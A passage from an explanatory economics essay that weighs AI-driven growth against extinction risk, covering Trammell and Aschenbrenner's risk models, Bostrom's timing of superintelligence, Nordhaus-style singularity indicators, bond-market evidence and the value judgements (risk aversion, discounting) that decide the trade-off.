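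The simulation sets γ at 1.5 and both the discount rate and technology growth at 2 per cent. The yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today, peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent in about 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for a very large acceleration. Safety measures that cut the risk in every future year by 2.6 per cent would achieve as much. The starting risk is also an assumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see.

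With the simulation's values, humanity can survive indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. The growth rate can keep falling, but it must still exceed about 0.5 per cent a year in year 1,000. A fixed number of human researchers would fall far short of this. With β, the difficulty of new ideas, at 3 and no help from machines, technology grows only with the cube root of time. On these assumptions, a world with a stable population would need AI, or something else that keeps research effort growing, to avoid eventual catastrophe.

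Aschenbrenner's original model gave less hopeful results in some cases. If larger economies are much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish rapidly, he finds that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid in the end.

### When the danger comes from each new step

A laboratory takes a risk when it creates a new virus, no matter how long the world has been at its current level of technology. Researchers call this transition risk or step risk, as opposed to state risk, which comes from living with technology that already exists.

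Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk from new technology as proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the rate of technological progress. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. Ten inventions that each have a 2 per cent chance of ending the world carry a total risk of 18 per cent, whether they take a decade or a century. Jones's models of dangerous research and dangerous AI treat risk this way. If ζ is above 1, inventions are more dangerous when many arrive together, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before the next arrives.

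The table shows what happens to a total risk of 18 per cent when technology advances twice as fast and policy stays the same.

| How yearly risk responds to speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | 9.5% |
| Less than in proportion (ζ = 0.5) | 13% |
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | 18% |
| More than in proportion (ζ = 2) | 33% |

If all the danger comes from new steps, a society can make itself perfectly safe by stopping for good, but not by slowing down, because it would still take every step eventually.

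Better policy can make acceleration safer here too. If society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which equals 5 when b = 2 and γ = 1.5. Faster progress leads the planner to take stricter precautions, and in the model those precautions protect against every current experiment at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases offers this kind of shared protection, but safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their equation overstates the effect.

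The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate depends on the mix of the two risks. Suppose that at 2 per cent growth, existing technology brings a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and new steps add 0.025 per cent, and that the risk from new steps rises with the square of the growth rate. For a given amount of progress, total risk is then lowest at 4 per cent growth. At 8 per cent it is the same as at 2 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is three times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an argument that supports somewhat faster growth may not support explosive growth.

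### AI and safety policy that comes too late

In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, the case in which acceleration may not help. Their main result also concerns technology as a whole, so it does not cover speeding up AI while vaccines, computer security and other defences advance at their usual pace.

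They don't oppose strict regulation of AI either. In their model, growth reduces danger largely because it leads society to adopt strict regulation of dangerous technology sooner. Their argument therefore doesn't support faster AI development with permanently light regulation.

If safety policy follows a fixed timetable instead of responding to technology, acceleration can be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x measures how weak safety policy is. Regardless of technology, x falls with the inverse square of time. Humanity may survive if technology grows slower than linearly over time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster.

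A delay between danger and regulation can have a similar effect. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and rises in proportion to technology. Once technology reaches 2.7 times today's level, society is rich enough to want to remove the danger completely. The table gives the total risk at three growth rates, depending on when society acts.

| When society removes the danger | 2% growth | 4% growth | 20% growth |
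|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 10 years later | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| 20 years later | 14% | 12% | 52% |
| In year 50, whatever the technology | 8% | 15% | Almost 100% |

At 4 per cent growth, acceleration still lowers total risk if politicians take 20 years to act, but no longer does if they take about 30. At 20 per cent growth, acceleration raises total risk if they take little more than ten years. Laws and treaties often take that long, so the argument is weakest for the kind of growth that full automation might bring.

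Wealth may also fail to produce safety at all. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner with no rivals, but they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result, and they call for more research on such failures. If competition between countries or companies drives AI development, the policy failure could well be severe and lasting.

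### The people who would die while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about existential risk for more than two decades, defends developing AI quickly for the sake of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people who care only about the current population should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to arrive.

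He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

where δ is a one-time risk of extinction. The limit is 97 per cent. This is far above Jones's cutoff of about 25 per cent for a doubling of life expectancy, mainly because the assumed medical gain is so much larger. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's limit would be 33 per cent.

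These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. The calculation is much less extreme when people can wait for safety research. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, a year's delay means that 2.5 per cent of people die before the launch, four fifths of whom would have survived it. Another year's wait is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. The next table gives the best delay when future years are not discounted.

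| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very slowly, people die during the delay while the risk barely drops, and if it falls very quickly, a short delay is enough.

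These short delays depend heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 8 months. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be almost 11 years. Discounting future years by 3 per cent would also lengthen the 8-month delay, to 2.6 years, because much of the benefit lies centuries away.

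Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with safety work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause lasts about 4 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

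In a similar scenario, where AGI would normally take another five years and the initial risk is 20 per cent, it would be best to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is risky if nobody can guarantee the pause. He notes that a leading company could use its lead for safety work, but estimates that such leads now last only a few months. A pause of more than a year would probably need the cooperation of rivals or governments. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends.

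Medical advances made without AGI would weaken the case for hurrying. If people could expect such advances to slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AGI launch. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, although narrower medical AI might help.

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay of a few decades. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who gives future people full weight. He said in a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that concern for existing people alone is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

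Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading fits the paper's advice to reach AGI quickly better than its proposed pause before deployment. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, but he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. Even someone who cares only about people alive today can reject the hurry if they think the risk is high and that a few years of work would reduce it substantially.

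## What the evidence says about a coming acceleration

Most of the growth rates in the preceding sections come from models. Economists have also looked at world history, national statistics, and the prices of bonds and shares for signs of an acceleration. Growth has sped up enormously in the past, but national statistics show little sign that it is speeding up now, and market prices are hard to interpret.

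### The long record

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration of the distant past as a loop between people and ideas:

1. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population rose with technology.
2. A larger population has more inventors. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology grows at a rate proportional to population.
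3. Population growth is then also proportional to population, which makes the path hyperbolic.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population since one million BC. Population growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and this relationship accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

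In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. In his estimate, each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, and the median path reaches infinity in 2047. He thought the result should make people less confident that steady growth will continue, though he didn't expect output to become infinite.

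Neither curve fits recent decades. For today's population of about eight billion, Kremer's relationship gives population growth of more than 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Without its random shocks, Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047 only if the world economy was already growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3 per cent growth, it takes about 60 years to reach infinity.

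The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the same rate. Growth in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years. AI could restore the loop if extra output went toward artificial researchers. The long record therefore supports the idea that growth can accelerate when the number of researchers rises with output, but it does not show when that might happen again.

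Critics also doubt the ancient data. For most of the world before 1500, population figures are informed guesses, and output is usually estimated by multiplying those guesses by an assumed income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued that such data can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped once or twice, for example with the Industrial Revolution. Smooth acceleration would be a reason to expect more of it. If growth jumped for separate reasons each time, another jump would need a new cause, and the historical record wouldn't show whether AI is one.

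### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for more recent signs of a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. If machines were becoming gross substitutes for labour, productivity growth and capital's share of income should rise before a singularity. Computers and software should also make up more of the capital stock, because they are the machines that replace thinking.

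His data, which ended in the 2010s, gave two weakly positive results out of six. The table compares his results with July 2026 readings from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of indicators that builds on his work.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are gross substitutes | Unclear | Left out, too hard to measure |
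| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | Left out, could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Rising |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Left out for now, too hard to measure |

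In a numerical example, Nordhaus found that growth begins to accelerate once capital receives more than 80 per cent of income. He extended the two rising trends in his data and estimated that a singularity was at least a century away. This estimate assumes that the trends continue at their old pace, and the date would be much closer if AI accelerated them. His calculation is therefore better evidence that a singularity had not begun than that it is a century away.

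Nordhaus also checked whether official statistics were missing rapid growth from digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should seem to get more output from the same measured inputs. He found no such surge in productivity outside information technology.

In October 2025, Philip Trammell said in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Economics of AI* that he had extended Nordhaus's series, added some similar ones, and found them "just as flat" as when Nordhaus measured them. He presumably meant that their trends had not changed, since Nordhaus had found two of them rising slowly.

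Trammell's main addition is the network-adjusted capital share. Suppose a customer pays $5 for a cup of coffee, of which $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers. The suppliers in turn pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. The network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of the $5 that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If every supplier divided its revenue as the café does, that share would be half.

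If this share reached 100 per cent for some product, machines could keep making it without human work at any stage. Reaching 100 per cent for computer chips would be an early warning, because automated chip factories could supply the computing power for automating everything else. Trammell found that the share for semiconductors has always been around 50 per cent. However, the US government publishes detailed enough data only every five years, so a recent change might not show yet.

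### The latest readings

The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators and updates them monthly. For each one, researchers estimate how it behaved up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, then simulate many versions of the later years in which it stays near its 2010 level. They call the actual value strong evidence of a transformation if it is higher than at least 95 per cent of the simulated ones, and mild evidence if it is higher than 80 to 95 per cent.

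In July 2026, they rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral:

- **Strong:** capital's share of income, and software and R&D as a share of business capital.
- **Mild:** real interest rates, computing equipment as a share of all business equipment, software's share of software and R&D capital, and growth in electricity generation.
- **Neutral:** growth of output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use, and both measures of the network-adjusted capital share.

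If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 would probably be rated mild or strong by chance, so six is more than expected. But the method counts an old trend as evidence of a transformation even if it merely continues. This explains both strong ratings, because capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D were already rising before modern AI existed. The researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

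Even the rise in the capital share is in dispute. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast conversation with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, mentions research in which the US labour share has not fallen once the accounting rules are held constant. If that is right, one of the two strong signals comes partly from how statisticians define income.

The share of computing equipment has also been a misleading signal before. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), it fell between 2000 and 2015 and has since returned to its early-2000s level. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s, as MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* reports, before the decline that Jones and Tonetti describe. Nordhaus's test would have given a positive result in 2000, just before the trend reversed.

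Output growth, the most direct measure, remains around its historical average. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no obvious increase in US growth. Since the early 2000s, growth has exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

A small acceleration would be hard to see in these figures. Annual growth typically differs from its average by about 2 percentage points, so a permanent rise from 2 to 3 per cent would take around 16 years to stand out clearly, and a rise to 2.5 per cent would take more than 60. A jump to 10 per cent would be visible within a year or two. Current growth figures are therefore evidence against an explosion already under way, but they are consistent with both the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti expect and no acceleration at all.

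### Work and the use of AI

AI might affect jobs before it affects total output. The Stanford lab and ADP, a payroll company, follow 25,000 American firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between then and April 2026, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by 1.1 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 3.8 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and rose by 2.0 per cent in the least exposed.

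These young workers made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample. Even if all of them had the most exposed jobs, a gap of 5.8 points would lower total employment growth by only about 0.4 points a year. An effect of this size could be real and still barely show in national statistics.

The cause is uncertain too. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, which suggests that AI is replacing some of these workers. But a Danish study found the same age pattern whether or not firms encouraged their staff to use AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to exposure to remote work. Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between exposure to AI and total US employment.

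The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that two series of surveys show use of AI for work still rising towards 50 per cent of respondents, while a third shows a recent decline. American firms use AI more than British, German and Australian firms but expect little further increase, whereas firms in the other three countries expect to catch up. If half of workers use a tool and productivity growth hasn't changed, either the average gain is still small or firms have yet to reorganise their work around it. Robots and autonomous vehicles, which matter more for replacing physical work, are among the technologies with the largest gaps between current and expected use.

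### Building data centres

Spending on AI can raise output growth before anyone becomes more productive by using AI. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasters expect it to reach about $755 billion in 2026, based on the companies' guidance. The increase forecast for 2026 would equal about 1.2 per cent of US GDP, although the total includes some spending unrelated to AI and some outside the United States.

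A new data centre counts towards GDP when companies build it, whatever they later use it for, but imported chips don't add to US output. If half of the 2026 increase pays for imports or foreign projects, the rest adds about 0.6 percentage points to that year's growth. This effect lasts only while spending keeps rising. If the companies spent $755 billion again in 2027, data centres would add nothing to that year's growth, and if spending returned to its 2025 level, they would subtract about 0.6 points.

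Gains from using AI would appear in total factor productivity, which shows no break from its earlier trend. The data so far suggest an investment boom without a measurable productivity boom.

The companies are clearly planning for AI to have larger effects than Acemoglu estimated. If the equipment loses a fifth of its value each year and investors want a return of 10 per cent, the $755 billion would have to earn about $230 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of US GDP. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about that percentage over ten years, and the $755 billion is only one year's spending. However, the companies can sell to the whole world, not only the United States, and they may be wrong about demand.

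### Why GDP might understate a transformation

Official growth figures weight each product's growth by its share of spending at the time. If the quantity of a product rises by 50 per cent in a year when it accounts for 4 per cent of spending, it adds about 2 percentage points to output growth. If it accounts for only 1 per cent, it adds half a point. Even enormous improvements therefore add little when a product's price falls quickly and people spend less on it.

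Trammell takes this further by imagining two histories that start and end with the same goods, technology and people, but in which people invent things in a different order. Measured growth over the whole period can differ between the two unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides their spending in the same way at every income. He says measured growth could in principle be any number, even with perfect data.

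This weakens any definition of explosive growth as a fixed rate of GDP growth, because AI could change medicine, science and warfare within a few years while GDP grows by 5 per cent a year. But if machines could do all work and keep multiplying, spending would shift towards whatever they made, and it is hard to imagine the acceleration staying out of the GDP figures for long.

### What interest rates should show

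Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they might respond years before output does. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this case in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Their reasoning follows from the saving rule that appeared earlier in a different form:

r = ρ + γ·g_c + δ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g_c is expected consumption growth and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. People who expect to be much richer or to die have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Expecting either rapid growth or extinction should therefore raise real interest rates. Using data from several dozen countries, Chow and his co-authors find that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

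The size of the effect depends on how likely investors think each outcome is. The next table gives a simple calculation, based on this theory, of how much the interest rate on a ten-year bond should rise. "Fast growth" means that consumption growth jumps from 2 to 20 per cent a year after five years.

| What investors expect within ten years | Rise in the rate, γ = 1 | Rise in the rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
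| 10% chance of fast growth | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% chance of fast growth | 3.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 10% chance of extinction | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% chance of extinction | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |

If investors thought either outcome was as likely as not, rates would be far above recent levels. A 10 per cent chance would be hard to detect, because government borrowing and inflation fears can also move rates by a percentage point. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated ten-year real rates as neutral for June 2026 and as mild evidence a month later, describing them both times as elevated but within their historical range. Demand for money to build data centres may have pushed them up.

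Investors could also be wrong. Someone who bets on a catastrophe can't collect after it happens, and an investor who expects fast growth in ten years may lose money until then. Prices might therefore respond slowly even if some well-informed people were confident that AI would soon transform the economy.

### How bonds reacted to new AI models

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tested the theory more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They measured how US bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay, changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors think rapid growth or extinction was more likely, long-term yields should have risen.

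Bond yields typically fell instead and stayed lower for weeks. Long-term yields fell the most, and the fall appeared in ordinary government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds. In the standard theory, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign that greater uncertainty about growth explained the fall.

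This is evidence against the idea that each new model made investors think transformative AI was closer. The evidence is limited because there were only a few major releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. The study also measures changes in beliefs, so a release that disappointed investors could lower yields even if they still thought transformative AI was fairly likely.

### AI shares as insurance

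Yields might also fall because investors fear that AI will make them poorer. The interest-rate formula assumes that bondholders share in the growth, but *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who might not.

In his model, a singularity raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's own consumption falls by a quarter. Most of the gains go to founders and other private owners, whose shares the household can't buy. Publicly traded AI shares also pay out more after a singularity, so the household will pay a high price for them as partial insurance.

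The next table gives Chen's ratios of share prices to yearly dividends, with γ at 4.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A yearly chance of 1 per cent doubles the price of AI shares relative to others. Extinction risk reduces this price difference, because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide. High AI share prices could therefore mean that investors expect large profits, or that they fear for their own incomes.

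The same fear would lower interest rates. With γ at 4, a 25 per cent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable. If such a fall had a 1 per cent chance each year, savers would accept a safe interest rate about 2 percentage points lower. (Chen doesn't give this figure, but it follows from his assumptions.) Belief in transformative AI can therefore raise or lower interest rates, depending on whether bondholders expect to gain from it.

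Chen shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't test whether it is true. His main comparison with real prices is that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen about 50 per cent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which higher profits could also explain. The model's price-dividend ratios are also far below the actual ratio for the S&P 500, which has been above 50 in recent years. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface and most of an appendix, and he acknowledges that one proposition about blocking AI development is wrong as written. That error doesn't affect the prices in the table.

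### What experts expect

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a few per cent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference largely to expectations about AGI. According to the paper, AI researchers anticipate AGI but most economists don't, and the low forecasts consider only the abilities of recent models.

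In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that Karger and colleagues describe, most of the disagreement instead comes from differing views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The survey is better evidence of why experts disagree, because the institute asked people directly, whereas O'Neill and colleagues compared published studies. The finding also means that faster progress in AI won't by itself settle the dispute. Two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 and still expect very different growth in 2040, because one of them thinks bottlenecks will remain.

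Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all work depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the organisers asked instead about machines that could do every occupation, the forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, which makes growth explosive in Trammell and Korinek's models. The same experts therefore seem to expect the conditions for explosive growth in either the 2040s or the next century, depending on the wording.

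Such forecasts have also changed quickly. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Some of this change is a reasonable response to rapid progress, but a forecast that shifts by 30 years within six years is a weak basis for planning.

### How much warning the statistics would give

A gradual acceleration would give decades of warning. In both accelerating examples from the first section, growth rises from 2 to 4 per cent at least 20 years before it reaches 20 per cent.

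An explosion that starts in AI research could be much faster. Chan and colleagues calculated that software progress could speed up tenfold in about a year and a half, and most of the change during that time could happen inside a few companies. Trammell compares relying on Nordhaus's indicators to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. The indicators can show that a transformation has begun, but not that one is about to. Measures of how much research AI already does would give more warning of this kind of explosion, although they don't yet show how much faster research is getting.

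Sudden change is also possible without a software explosion. In the model where rising wages eventually make robots worth buying, the capital share stays constant and growth looks normal until then. In that case, the price of a robot that could do a worker's job would give more warning than any of Nordhaus's indicators.

An example with invented numbers shows how much flat statistics should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives a 20 per cent chance to a gradual acceleration already under way, 20 per cent to a sudden one later and 60 per cent to neither. Suppose also that the statistics would have a 20 per cent chance of looking flat if a gradual acceleration were under way, and a 90 per cent chance otherwise. After seeing flat statistics, the person should lower the chance of a gradual acceleration from 20 to about 5 per cent and raise the chance of a sudden one later from 20 to about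 24 per cent.

Statistics from other countries might also help show whether an acceleration is coming. When asked how someone in France in 1700 could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution, Trammell suggested looking abroad, since industry later spread to France from Britain. Leading French economists of the eighteenth century thought wealth came from the land, so they thought it was a mistake for people to move to cities. Trammell's figures for chips and other products cover only the United States, and he notes that many industries in Japan are already more automated.

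## The value judgements that decide the answer

Two people can agree on how fast AI will make the economy grow and how likely it is to kill everyone, yet disagree about whether to build it. They may differ over how much extra wealth improves a life, how much future generations matter, or whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Economists have some evidence on the value of wealth, but estimating it still requires judgement.

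### How quickly extra money loses its value

In Jones's yes-or-no model, 10 per cent growth justifies a 35 per cent risk of extinction if γ, the curvature of utility, is close to 1, and a 4.9 per cent risk if γ is 2. His equation gives a risk of 10 per cent if γ is 1.5. Economists' estimates of γ, based on several kinds of behaviour, cover this whole range.

**Saving and investing.** In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies. They found that published estimates are too high on average, because some results are more likely to be published than others. After correcting for this, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that the values economists assume in their models are systematically higher than the estimates.

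**Working hours.** If γ is 2, doubling someone's wage and consumption halves what an hour's pay is worth to them, so they should want to work much less. If γ is 1, an hour's pay is worth the same as before. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) used this reasoning to estimate γ at about 1. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce working hours more sharply than in any of the 33 studies it draws on.

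**The value of life.** In Jones's model, a 1 per cent rise in income raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v per cent. With v at 6, that is 1.2 per cent if γ is 1 and 2.2 per cent if γ is 2. The studies of changes over time that Jones cites in *Life and Growth* fit the higher figure. But Kaplow's *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* reports estimates of only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, which are hard to explain even with γ below 1. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* gives about 0.55 per cent for affluent countries and 1 per cent for poorer ones.

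This evidence doesn't favour 2 over 1, so Jones's caution at γ = 2 depends partly on his choice of γ. It also comes only from people with incomes near today's, whereas the model's results depend on the value of consumption at 50 or 1,000 times today's level. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) implies that going from 1,000 to 2,000 times today's consumption improves a life as much as doubling today's consumption. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer a higher γ for very large gains, regardless of how people respond to wage rises.

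### Whether new goods raise the ceiling

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell develops his objection that new products can raise the upper limit on utility. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less utility, and that total utility approaches an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else.

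In his model, people spread their spending over a range of goods, n. With Jones's values and γ at 2, utility becomes

u = n · (7 − n/c)

where n and consumption c both equal 1 today. The ceiling is now 7n, so it rises with the range of goods. Only products that differ enough from existing ones raise n. A bigger loaf of bread doesn't, because people could already buy two loaves.

New goods also affect how cautious people become as they get richer. In this model, the value of a year of life relative to consumption is

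v = 7c/n − 1

If n grows as fast as consumption, v stays at 6 forever. In Jones's model with a 1 per cent yearly risk and 10 per cent growth, society would then never reach the point where it should turn the AI off. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell therefore doubts that growth must keep raising concern for safety, although his paper with Aschenbrenner relies on that idea.

The cutoff depends on whether AI brings new goods sooner. Suppose the range of goods grows by 0.5 per cent a year without AI, and AI gives everyone infinite amounts of every good that exists. If the range still grows by 0.5 per cent a year with AI, the cutoff remains 7.1 per cent. If AI doubles that rate to 1 per cent, the cutoff rises to 38 per cent. At 2 per cent, which equals the discount rate, welfare with AI becomes infinite and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

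Economists can't measure the growth of n directly. Suppose that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the interest rate is 3 per cent and people discount the future at 1 per cent. If the goods never change, γ is 1. If n grows by 1 per cent a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1 per cent, and γ is 2. Trammell thinks this could help explain why people seem more averse to risk than to unequal consumption over time. But he notes that expensive habits or competition with richer neighbours could also explain it, and those wouldn't raise the ceiling.

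Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure the growth of utility without listing goods at all. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Therefore

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + discount rate − interest rate

The last two terms together give the rate at which an extra dollar loses its value. Between 1940 and 2024, the VSL in the United States grew by 6.0 per cent a year, without adjusting for inflation, and an extra dollar lost 3.7 per cent of its value each year. Lifetime utility thus grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption, gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling on utility.

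The sevenfold figure is fragile. Trammell and Jones acknowledge that if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their baseline also implies a fall of about a fifth since 1980, despite the internet and mobile phones. That fall may come from joining two different VSL series, but joining them also makes the overall rise less reliable. People may also pay more for safety because they fear death more, for example if fewer of them believe in heaven. The work therefore gives good reason to doubt that the ceiling is fixed, but it doesn't show how much AI would raise it.

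### How much weight the future gets

Philosophers and economists who discount the future very little argue that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live. This view can favour caution, since extinction would destroy the whole future, but in Jones's model it does so only if AI leaves mortality unchanged.

The table gives his cutoffs for a singularity when γ is 2. The effective discount rate without AI is 2 per cent in the first column and 0.55 per cent in the second.

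| Effect of AI on mortality | Usual discounting | Low discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Halves it | 30.4% | 91.2% |

In the top row, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling even without AI. AI mainly helps the generations who live before that happens, whereas extinction harms every generation. The acceptable risk therefore falls towards zero as the discount rate does.

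Lower mortality has the opposite effect because, in the model, it never happens without AI. The birth rate stays the same, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After 100 years it is 1.6 times as large as it would have been, and after 1,000 years about 150 times. With low discounting, a constant yearly benefit adds up to 2,000 years' worth with AI and 182 without it, so a planner will accept a very high risk of losing the future for the chance to make it 11 times as valuable.

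Jones checks whether faster population growth explains the whole result. He considers a world where the same number of people, N, are born each year and each lives for LE years. Without discounting, welfare is

(1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

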